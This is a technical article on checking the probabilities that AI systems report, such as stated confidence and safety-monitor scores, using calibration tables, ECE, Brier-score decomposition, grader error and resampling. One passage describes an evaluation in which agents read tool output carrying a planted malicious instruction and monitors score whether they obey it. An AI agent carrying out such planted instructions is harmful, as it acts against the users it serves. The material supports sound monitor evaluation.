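# Verifying the probabilities that AI systems report, using the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes

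## The joint distribution of an AI's probabilities and the outcomes

Forecast verification compares a set of forecasts with what happened. Meteorologists developed much of the method, as Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery note. A weather service that announces chances of rain soon has a long record of probabilities, and of wet and dry days to compare them with. AI systems now produce the same kind of record. A language model answers a question and adds that it is 90% sure. A monitor, a program that watches conversations or an AI agent's actions, gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be harmful. People use these numbers to decide which answers to check by hand and which actions to stop, so they need to know whether predictions given a probability of 0.9 come true nine times in ten, and whether the probability tends to be lower when the answer is wrong.

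Two quantities per case are enough to verify the probabilities that an AI system reports. The report, written f, is the probability that the system states or outputs for an event. The outcome, written x, is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

### Where the reports come from

When an AI reports its confidence in an answer, the event is "this answer is correct". *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to get this number from a language model: asking for it, reading it from token probabilities, measuring agreement among sampled answers, and probing the model's internal states.

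The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) uses a prompt that requests only a number from 0 to 100, runs it several times and averages the replies. Models tend to give numbers near the top of the scale. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models for an integer from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They also offered the models a bet on the same questions: one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that acted on a confidence of 90% would always answer. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had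 stated a confidence of 90 or more.

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every candidate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses these probabilities for the digit that expresses confidence. The method averages over all ten digits, weighting each by its probability and counting digit d as d/10 + 0.05, regardless of which digit the model writes. If a model puts 60% on the digit 9 and 40% on the digit 7, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to ask the model whether its answer is true or false and take the probability of the word "true".

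Many companies do not publish token probabilities. An outsider can instead sample the model by asking it the same question several times, with some randomness, and counting how often the answers agree. This takes roughly ten times the computation, according to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), and it produces a score for the question, not for any particular answer.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Ghosh and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether sampled answers would disagree. Disagreement is related to whether an answer is correct, but it is a different event. Someone therefore still has to establish how a probe's output, a number between 0 and 1, relates to correctness.

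Monitors often work the same way. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The probes take activations the model already computes and convert them into a score from 0 to 1 for whether a conversation is high-stakes. Other monitors are separate models. The example output in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, for a still from a war film, has a violence score of 0.86 and a graphic-violence score of 0.38. The guide describes such scores as the model's confidence that the content belongs to the category. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes earlier documentation that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The current guide lacks that sentence, but it warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as OpenAI upgrades the model. Neither wording does much to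 settle whether the scores are probabilities. A score behaves like a probability if events happen about as often as it implies, which one can check by counting outcomes.

Estimating the joint distribution by counting requires an outcome for every reported probability. When the probability is that an answer is correct, a grader determines the outcome by comparing the answer with a reference. Ghosh and colleagues automated this grading and had a human check 200 of the grades, of which 195 were correct. When a monitor reports the probability of harm, someone must first define harm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used agents that had just read a tool's output containing a planted malicious instruction. The outcome was 1 if the agent then carried out the instruction.

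The outcome to check a probability against also depends on when the system reports it. A reasoning model can state its confidence before it starts thinking or after it has answered. Finlay and colleagues point out that the early number estimates how often the model would solve the problem over many attempts, while the late number estimates whether the particular answer it gave is correct. A tester who checks both against the same target is comparing at least one of them with the wrong outcome.

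### Two ways to factor one distribution

Verifiers of weather forecasts mostly reduced their pairs of forecasts and outcomes to a score until Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, proposed studying the whole joint distribution, p(f,x), which records how often each forecast occurs with each outcome. Murphy and Winkler (1992), in *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, applied this approach to probability forecasts in particular.

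A joint distribution is hard to read directly, so they split it into a conditional part and a marginal part. There are two ways to do this. The calibration-refinement factorization starts from the reports:

p(f,x) = p(x|f) p(f)

Here p(x|f) is how often the event happens among cases with report f, and p(f) is how often the system uses that report. Calibration is how closely each report f agrees with p(x|f). Refinement depends only on p(f). A forecaster who reports 0.5 every day is very unrefined, even if well calibrated.

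The likelihood-base-rate factorization starts from the outcomes:

p(f,x) = p(f|x) p(x)

In this factorization, p(f|x) gives two distributions of reports, one for cases where the event happened and one for cases where it did not. The difference between them is discrimination. The other factor, p(x), is determined by the base rate π, the share of cases in which the event happens. For confidence in answers, π is the model's accuracy, and for a monitor, it is the prevalence of harm. Because π is separate from the distributions of reports, this factorization is the one to use when a system moves to harder questions or rarer harms.

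Both products give the same joint distribution, so they contain the same information. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, counts the numbers needed to specify that distribution when forecasters may use 13 different probabilities for a yes-or-no event. The distribution then has 26 cells, which must sum to one, so 25 numbers determine it. A verifier who publishes only a single score reduces those 25 numbers to one.

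The factorization that conditions on the outcome is less safe to use alone than the one that conditions on the forecast, because judging forecasts only on cases with a particular outcome can favor the worse forecaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every one of those forecasts. Over all cases, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But among only the cases where the observed value was very high, roughly the top 5%, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35. Similarly, if an operator reviews a monitor only on confirmed incidents, a monitor that outputs 0.99 for everything will look excellent. Checking non-events and calibration as well would reveal the problem.

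*Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) applied this approach to seasonal forecasts from a branch of the US National Weather Service. For each of 102 areas, forecasters gave probabilities that the coming month or season would be cool, near normal or warm, and that it would be dry, near normal or wet. Each category covered a third of the weather of 1961–90. By the usual overall skill score, the forecasts were barely better than giving every category a probability of one third every time.

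The joint distribution was more useful than the skill score. In the seasonal temperature forecasts with a lead of about two weeks, the average probability of a warm outcome was 0.35, but warm outcomes occurred about 49% of the time. The difference between the average forecast and the base rate, here about −0.14, is the unconditional bias. The forecasts were strongly biased toward cool outcomes because the late 1990s were warmer than the reference period and the forecasters had not allowed for it. But warm outcomes were more frequent when the forecast probability of warmth was higher, so the forecasters could tell likely warm seasons from unlikely ones. Wilks therefore suggested a linear correction of the probabilities, which would help future forecasts to the extent that the bias persisted. Nobody could have derived that correction from the skill score, because forecasts with no information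 could have earned the same score.

### A running example of 1,000 answers

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and reports one of three probabilities with each answer. The numbers are invented and small enough to check by hand.

| Report | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 180 | 120 | 300 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.50 |
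| All | 680 | 320 | 1,000 | 0.68 |

Reading the joint distribution by rows gives the calibration-refinement factorization. The model is right 80% of the time when it reports 0.9, 60% when it reports 0.7, and 50% when it reports 0.5. It is therefore overconfident by ten percentage points at 0.9 and 0.7, and well calibrated at 0.5. The model reports 0.9 for 50% of its answers, 0.7 for 30% and 0.5 for 20%, and these row totals are p(f).

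The columns give the other factorization. The base rate is 0.68. Dividing each column by its total shows how the reports are spread among right answers and among wrong ones:

| Report | Among the 680 correct | Among the 320 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 58.8% | 31.3% |
| 0.7 | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 14.7% | 31.3% |

A correct answer is nearly twice as likely as a wrong one to get a probability of 0.9. But almost a third of the wrong answers also get 0.9, the model's highest confidence, so its probabilities discriminate only modestly between correct and wrong answers. A user who acts on every 0.9 answer without checking will act on 100 errors.

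Any cell can be used to check that both readings describe the same table. Of the 1,000 answers, 400 were given a probability of 0.9 and were correct, a share of 0.40. Reading by rows gives this share as 0.80 × 0.50, and reading by columns gives it as 0.588 × 0.68. The six cells must sum to 1, so only five of them are free, and both readings also use five numbers. Reading by rows takes three shares correct and two frequencies of use, while reading by columns takes the base rate and two numbers for each of two distributions.

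### Four summary scores

Papers on AI confidence seldom print such a table. They print some of four scores, all of which one can compute from it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between report and event frequency. In practice testers sort the reports into bins and average over the bins, weighting each by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | share correct in bin b − average report in bin b |

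With only three distinct reports, each can be its own bin. The gaps are 0.10, 0.10 and 0, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between report and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (f − x)²

A correct answer with report 0.9 adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, so the 500 answers in the top row add 4 + 81 = 85. The middle row adds 180 × 0.09 + 120 × 0.49 = 75. In the bottom row every answer adds 0.25, whatever the outcome, for a total of 50. The sum over all 1,000 answers is 210, so the Brier score is 0.210. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the errors on "rain" and on "no rain" separately, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives 0.420 here. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires knowing which version each paper uses.

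Is 0.210 good? That depends on how hard the questions are to call. The Brier skill score compares it with the score of a forecaster who always reports the base rate:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / (π(1 − π))

The reference forecaster would score 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176, so the skill score is 1 − 0.210/0.2176, or about 0.035. Forecasts that vary between 0.5 and 0.9 therefore score only 3.5% better than a constant forecast of 0.68 for all thousand cases. A negative skill score would mean that the constant forecast did better.

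The last score is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is easiest to understand without the curve: it is the chance that a random case where the event happened has a higher report than a random case where it did not. Ties count half. In the form that Gao uses for monitors, with S⁺ the score of a random unsafe case and S⁻ that of a random safe one,

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

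Pure guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the reported probabilities. If the model in the example had reported 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its AUROC would be the same, but its calibration would be very poor.

ECE is computed from the row frequencies and AUROC from the two columns, so they can rank systems differently. The Brier score depends on both calibration and sorting, and can be split into these parts. In Brown's example of two sets of aircraft-icing forecasts, the long-range outlooks were close to perfectly calibrated. The short-term forecasts ran too high, and icing occurred on only about a quarter of the occasions when they gave it a probability of 0.5. Yet the short-term forecasts had the higher Brier skill score, 0.24 against 0.17, because they separated icing from non-icing conditions much better.

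### Many tables with the same ECE

The row frequencies have many ways to produce an ECE of 0.08. With the model's use of its three reports held fixed, the only requirement is that half the first gap, plus three tenths of the second, plus a fifth of the third equals 0.08. The direction of each gap makes no difference. The 0.9s and 0.7s could be perfect and the 0.5s right only 10% of the time. Once the reports themselves may vary, the tables diverge further:

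| System | Reports (times used) and share correct | Base rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.9 (500): 0.80; 0.7 (300): 0.60; 0.5 (200): 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.210 | 0.035 |
| One report for everything | 0.76 (1,000): 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.224 | −0.029 |
| Perfect separation | 0.92 (680): 1.00; 0.08 (320): 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.006 | 0.971 |
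| Underconfident | 0.9 (500): 1.00; 0.7 (300): 0.80; 0.5 (200): 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.106 | 0.211 |

All four systems have an ECE of 0.08, but they differ in other ways. The system that reports 0.76 for everything is useless for choosing which answers to check, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. The perfectly separating system has an AUROC of 1 and would let a user discard every error. The underconfident system's high reports should be raised, while those in the running example should be lowered.

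A low ECE is therefore easy to achieve. Finlay and colleagues observe that a model can appear well calibrated by predicting its average accuracy for every question, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) notes that two predictors with similar average calibration can convey very different confidence about individual cases. In 1950, Brier discussed a table of 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed only half of the forecasts in the top band, 0.80 to 1.00, which suggested to Brier that the forecaster should adjust the scale. But Brier added that even a good match between forecast and observed probabilities would not show how useful the forecasts were unless one also knew how often the forecaster used each category. That frequency is p(f), the factor in the first factorization that ECE uses only as weights.

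Real confidence signals differ in this way too. On their pooled test questions, Ghosh and colleagues found statistically indistinguishable ECEs for stated confidence (after mapping it onto probabilities), a probe, and agreement among samples. On the questions where all three signals were available, agreement among samples had the worst ECE and the best Brier score.

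## Collecting forecasts and outcomes for a test

The running example took its reports and outcomes as given. In a real test, the tester has to decide what counts as the event, how to ask for the probability, how many cases to collect and how to turn them into frequencies. Some of these decisions can shift an ECE by 0.03 or 0.04 even if the model stays the same.

### The event and the grader

As Finlay and colleagues pointed out, a reported confidence can mean either the probability that one particular answer is correct or the model's success rate over many attempts. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that success rate by grading many sampled answers to each question. A joint distribution in which the outcome x is 0 or 1 requires only one graded answer for each report.

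Classifiers have a different ambiguity, because a language model that labels a message harmful or harmless usually states its confidence in the label it chose rather than its probability of harm. If it answers "harmless" with confidence 0.95, its probability of harm is 0.05. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, recommend always making this conversion, and argue that model confidence has a reputation for being unreliable partly because people skip it.

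The choice of grader can change the results of a test. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation and found that 61 used automated graders. Only 14 of those 61 compared the grader with human judgments. They then graded answers from four small open models by hand and ranked seven confidence scores by AUROC, once with the human grades and once with each of several automated graders. The score that ranked first with human grades often ranked fourth to sixth with a poor grader. For one model on trivia questions, the best and worst scores by human grades nearly swapped places, with average ranks of 6.3 and 1.3 under the poor graders.

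Grading errors also distort the event frequencies, and here the effect is easy to calculate. Call the chance that the grader accepts a correct answer its sensitivity, and the chance that it rejects a wrong one its specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected share of accepted answers:

accepted share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

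They illustrate it with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so that the accepted share is 0.6 times the true share plus 0.3. Applied to each row of the running example, this gives:

| Report | True share correct | Accepted share | True gap | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

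The ECE changes little, from 0.08 to 0.092, but the diagnosis is wrong. The calibrated reports of 0.5 now look underconfident, and most of the overconfidence at 0.7 has disappeared. The frequencies also span 0.18 instead of 0.30, so the reports look less informative than they are.

A tester can recover the true share by subtracting 0.3 from the accepted share and dividing by 0.6. This requires human grades for a sample of both correct and wrong answers, because a single accuracy figure for the grader does not determine its sensitivity and specificity. The division also magnifies any error. With these error rates and an accepted share of 0.3, Lee and colleagues calculate that an interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 human-graded answers, however many answers the automated grader has processed.

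The correction also assumes that the grader errs equally often at every reported probability. Ilia and Aziz trace much of the distortion they found to errors that correlate with confidence, so a careful tester would include both high and low reports in the human-graded sample. Each model should also have its own correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing one across models can reverse a comparison while the result looks statistically secure. Using no correction is worse. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value when the grader's bias was substantial, and more test cases would only have narrowed them around the wrong number.

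### Asking for the number

Most prompts ask for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested whether the scale matters. They gave six models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models) 1,000 general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, 1,319 school mathematics problems and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. On the 0–100 scale, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

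Dai and Wang then varied the scale, adding a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. They scored each scale by metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well the model does the task itself. A value of 1 means that the confidence reports capture all the information available. All seven models did best on a scale from 0 to 20:

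| Model | Efficiency, 0–5 | Efficiency, 0–20 | Efficiency, 0–100 | ECE, 0–20 | ECE, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The gain from a 0–20 scale does not come from finer steps. The scale has 21 values, the same as the number of multiples of five from 0 to 100, and the models already gave multiples of five in about nine out of ten replies. Unusual ranges made the replies worse. On a scale from 60 to 100, the efficiency of GPT-5.2 fell to 0.69. When the prompt asked for a number between 3 and 38, up to a fifth of a model's replies were clearly outside the range.

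Some of the published figures are inconsistent. On each of the three datasets, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about two thirds of its answers a confidence of 100, and those answers were only one to five percentage points more accurate than its answers overall. With so many right and wrong answers tied at 100, its AUROC could be at most about 0.64 on each dataset, even if its lower confidence reports sorted the remaining answers perfectly, but Dai and Wang report an average of 0.79. The replies cluster so strongly that there is little doubt about that finding, but the advantage of the 0–20 scale rests on similar statistics and needs to be replicated.

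Sun and colleagues found even coarser reports when they tested nine models on three yes-or-no benchmarks, for 25 model-benchmark combinations in all. The number of distinct confidence levels for the chosen label ranged from 1 to 13, with a median of 6, and in the median combination 58% of cases shared one level. An operator who wants people to review the least confident 30% of cases may therefore find no threshold that selects them. When Sun and colleagues asked for three decimals in six of the combinations, the scores ranked cases less well in all six. Combining ten queries through a fitted regression raised the median number of levels to 228, but it ranked cases better than the single stated number in only 4 of the 25 combinations.

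For the tester, coarse reports have one advantage: as in the running example, nobody has to choose bins.

When confidence is measured by agreement among samples, the number of samples determines which values it can take. One sample allows only 0 or 1, and ten allow eleven values. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) simulated smaller numbers of samples from runs with 20 or 100 and found that the measured ECE fell steadily as the number grew, but improved little beyond 10 to 20. The ECEs of two systems tested with different numbers of samples are therefore not comparable, because using fewer samples makes the reports noisier and raises the ECE.

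Some replies contain no usable number. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) computes accuracy over all responses and the confidence metrics only over those with a valid report. That is reasonable, but models may fail to give a number more often on hard questions, and then the base rate in the table, which covers only valid reports, will be higher than the accuracy over all responses. A tester should publish the number of missing reports and the accuracy on those cases.

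### What to record with each case

Each case becomes one row of data, which should contain the raw reply, the probability extracted from it, the outcome, the grader, the exact prompt, the model version and the task the case came from. Without the task, a tester cannot tell whether high probabilities simply go to easy tasks, and it cannot be recovered later from pooled pairs of forecasts and outcomes. For a monitor, the row should also show how the case was chosen for labeling, since operators often investigate only the cases the monitor flagged.

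Cases that share a source also need a common identifier. Answers to five questions about one document, or forty actions from one agent run, tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases.

### How many cases

For a system with K possible reports, the joint distribution has 2K − 1 free numbers. That is 21 for a system that reports in tenths from 0 to 1, and 201 for one that reports whole numbers from 0 to 100. Murphy called this count the dimensionality of the verification problem, and argued that a verifier who computes fewer numbers leaves some aspect of the forecasts unexamined. Higher dimensionality also makes it harder to rank sets of forecasts. According to Brown, for plain yes-or-no forecasts, which have only three free numbers, certain pairs of statistics can establish that every user should prefer one set to another. With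 more dimensions, it is hard to find any combination of statistics that does so.

For a fixed number of cases, higher dimensionality also leaves fewer cases in each cell of the joint distribution. Eleven possible reports, five tasks and two outcomes give 110 cells and 109 free probabilities, since the probabilities must sum to one. A thousand cases would average about nine per cell, but many cells will be empty because models report a few values much more often than the rest.

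The precision of each frequency depends on the number of cases with that report. If the event happens with probability p in n independent cases, the standard error of the observed frequency is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 100 cases at p = 0.8, the standard error is √(0.16/100) = 0.04, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.88. This is enough to detect overconfidence in reports of 0.95, but not in reports of 0.85. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. In the running example, the standard errors are 0.018 for the 500 reports of 0.9, 0.028 for the 300 reports of 0.7 and 0.035 for the 200 reports of 0.5. The two gaps of 0.10 are more than three standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

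*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured the effect of sample size on ECE. It took one model's results on 771 test sentences, drew 100 random subsets of each of several sizes, and computed the ECE of every subset. For subsets of 50, the average ECE was 0.263 and the standard deviation was 0.038. For subsets of 500, these fell to 0.240 and 0.008. The last figure is somewhat low because subsets of 500 out of 771 overlap heavily. For fresh samples of 500, the standard deviation would be nearer 0.013.

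### Why a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a positive ECE

The average ECE in that experiment fell as the samples grew, although the model didn't change. ECE is biased upward in small samples because its formula takes absolute values. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 100 cases a probability of 0.8. The event will rarely happen in exactly 80 of them. It may happen in 77 or 84, and ECE counts either difference as a positive gap, so the differences add up instead of canceling.

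The size of the bias can be estimated from the standard errors of the bin frequencies, because chance errors in a frequency are roughly normal and the average absolute value of a normal error is about 0.8 times its standard deviation. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster's reports fall evenly into ten bins, centered on 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. With 1,000 cases, the standard errors of the ten frequencies average 0.040, so the expected ECE is about 0.03. With 100 cases it is about 0.10, and with 10,000 about 0.01. A system with a published ECE of 0.03 from 1,000 cases may therefore be perfectly calibrated. The running example, with its three well-filled rows, would have an expected ECE of about 0.017 if it were calibrated, so its ECE of 0.08 reflects real miscalibration.

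The bias need not cancel when two models are compared on the same test, because its size can differ between models, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the bias grows as the true calibration error shrinks, so it is worst where precision matters most. Debiased estimators subtract an estimate of the bias. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that they can give values slightly below zero, which an estimator with little bias must sometimes do when the true error is near zero.

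Squared measures have a related problem. Two parts of the Brier score are reliability, the average squared gap between report and event frequency, and resolution, the average squared distance of those frequencies from the base rate. Chance errors in the frequencies inflate both. With N cases in all, each report value adds about p(1 − p)/N to each part, where p is the event frequency for that value. These additions total 0.0007 in the running example, where reliability is 0.008. With eleven report values, frequencies near one half and only 200 cases, they would total 0.014, which is more than the running example's reliability.

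The resolution estimate also has an error in the opposite direction, because the base rate is estimated from the same sample. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, found that the standard formulas overestimate reliability. The formulas usually overestimate resolution too, and underestimate it mainly for systems that separate events from non-events almost perfectly. Ferro and Fricker proved that no unbiased decomposition exists and proposed one with smaller biases. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested it on simulated forecasts with six report values and 250 cases. The standard estimates of reliability and resolution were each about 0.003 too high on average, around a tenth of their true values. After correction, reliability was about 0.001 too low and resolution was off by 0.0003.

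### Choosing bins, or letting isotonic regression set them

When a system such as a probe reports many distinct values, a tester has to group them, and the choice of grouping changes the result. Dai and Wang computed the ECE of the same GPT-5.2 replies to MMLU questions in several ways. The ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins containing equal numbers of cases.

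The choice of bins also affects the reliability diagram, the usual plot of event frequency against reported probability, on which a calibrated system's points lie along the diagonal. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different.

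Their alternative, called CORP, replaces the choice of bins with one assumption: a higher report should never go with a lower event frequency. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing set of frequencies that fits the outcomes best. The standard method for computing it is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC convex hull*, describe in a few steps:

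1. Sort the cases by report, and start with one group for each distinct report.
2. Compute the event frequency in each group.
3. Look for two neighboring groups where the higher report has the lower frequency. Merge them and give the merged group its overall frequency.
4. Repeat until the frequencies never fall as the reports rise.

Here are 100 invented answers with five different reports:

| Report | Cases | Correct | Frequency | After first merge | After second merge |
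|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The frequency of correct answers falls from 0.70 for reports of 0.6 to 0.45 for reports of 0.7, so the algorithm merges those two groups into one with 16 correct answers out of 30. The merged frequency, 0.53, is below the 0.60 of the group with the next lowest report, so the algorithm merges those too, giving 28 out of 50. No other frequencies are out of order, so it stops with three bins. Any tester with the same data will get the same bins.

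CORP measures miscalibration by how much the Brier score improves when these frequencies replace the original reports. In the example, the score falls from 0.199 to 0.188, so miscalibration is 0.011. In the running example of 1,000 answers, the frequencies already rise with the reports, so the algorithm merges nothing and CORP's miscalibration equals the ordinary reliability term of 0.008.

In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, an earlier version of the paper, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) compared CORP with fixed and equally filled bins on simulated forecasts. CORP estimated the true frequencies more accurately at every sample size they tried. But the simulated forecasts were calibrated, which guaranteed CORP's assumption that the true frequency rises with the forecast. A language model whose reports of 1.0 are right less often than its reports of 0.9 would violate this assumption,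 and the algorithm would hide the reversal by merging the two groups, so the raw frequencies are worth checking first. CORP does not remove the small-sample bias either, because its miscalibration measure cannot be negative and chance alone will usually make it positive.

### Intervals by resampling

Simulation can show how much of a result could be chance. Each run keeps the reported probabilities but draws new outcomes as if the system were calibrated, so an event reported at 0.9 happens with probability 0.9. Computing the ECE or redrawing the diagram for each of a thousand runs shows the range of results a calibrated system would produce. On the diagram, Dimitriadis and colleagues call this range around the diagonal a consistency band. If the observed curve stays inside it, the data give little reason to reject calibration.

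The bootstrap estimates how much a score would vary from sample to sample. It draws as many cases as the test contains, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the score on the drawn cases and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The estimate is the range that holds the middle 95% of these scores. To compare two systems on the same cases, an evaluator uses the same draws for both and computes the difference in their scores on each draw.

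The test for calibration has to come from the simulated outcomes, because a bootstrap interval for ECE will almost always exclude zero, even for a perfectly calibrated system. Every resample adds its own chance errors to those already in the data, which pushes the ECE up again. In the running example, the resampled values would average about 0.086 instead of 0.08, because the 200 reports of 0.5 seldom come out exactly half correct. The effect can be large enough that the interval may not contain the estimate it accompanies, as *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) warns of its own bootstrap intervals.

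Both simulations treat the cases as independent. When forty actions come from one agent run, a bootstrap should draw whole runs, using the identifiers recorded earlier, because drawing single actions would make the interval too narrow. A test with 2,000 actions from 50 runs can be closer in precision to a test with 50 independent cases than to one with 2,000.

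## Measuring calibration and refinement

A tester can draw both parts of the calibration-refinement factorization in one figure. The upper panel shows p(x|f) as a reliability curve, the line through the points of a reliability diagram. The lower panel shows p(f) as a histogram of the reports. In the running example, the curve has three points, at (0.5, 0.50), (0.7, 0.60) and (0.9, 0.80), and the histogram bars below them are at 20%, 30% and 50%.

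Two straight lines make the curve easier to read. A point's vertical distance from the diagonal is its calibration error. The horizontal line marks the base rate of 0.68. If every point lay on that line, the event would be equally common at every reported probability, so the reports would carry no information about the outcome. The histogram shows how many cases are behind each point, which matters because a point far from the diagonal may rest on three cases or on half the data.

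### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

In 1973 Murphy showed that the Brier score combines the distances from these two lines with a term for the difficulty of the questions. The derivation takes a few steps. Take all the cases with report f, and let o be the event frequency among them. A share o of these cases has squared error (1 − f)², and the rest have f², so their average squared error is

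o(1 − f)² + (1 − o)f² = (f − o)² + o(1 − o)

The Brier score is the sum of two averages over all reports, with each report weighted by how often the system uses it. The first is the average of (f − o)², the calibration error. The second is the average of o(1 − o), the variance that remains in the outcomes once the report is known. According to *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026), Sanders had already found this two-part version.

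The remaining step uses the law of total variance. The outcomes have variance π(1 − π) overall, which equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the groups' frequencies. The average of o(1 − o) is therefore π(1 − π) minus the average of (o − π)². This gives

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ p(f) (f − o)²

resolution = Σ p(f) (o − π)²

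uncertainty = π(1 − π)

"Reliability" is a misleading name, because the term measures error and a lower value is better. Resolution is subtracted, so a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals the Brier score of a forecaster who always reports the base rate.

In the running example:

- reliability = 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0² = 0.008
- resolution = 0.5 × 0.12² + 0.3 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.18² = 0.0156
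- uncertainty = 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176

The Brier score is 0.008 − 0.0156 + 0.2176 = 0.210, as before. The Brier skill score is resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty, which is 0.0076/0.2176, or 0.035. The model's reports carry information, but miscalibration (0.008) cancels about half of the gain from resolution (0.0156).

The same arithmetic separates the four systems that all had an ECE of 0.08:

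| System | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.0080 | 0.0156 | 0.2176 | 0.2100 |
| One report for everything | 0.0064 | 0 | 0.2176 | 0.2240 |
| Perfect separation | 0.0064 | 0.2176 | 0.2176 | 0.0064 |
| Underconfident | 0.0080 | 0.0364 | 0.1344 | 0.1060 |

The underconfident system and the running example have almost the same reliability, but the underconfident system's Brier score is 0.104 lower. Of that difference, 0.083 comes from lower uncertainty, because the system answers 84% of its questions correctly, and 0.021 comes from better resolution.

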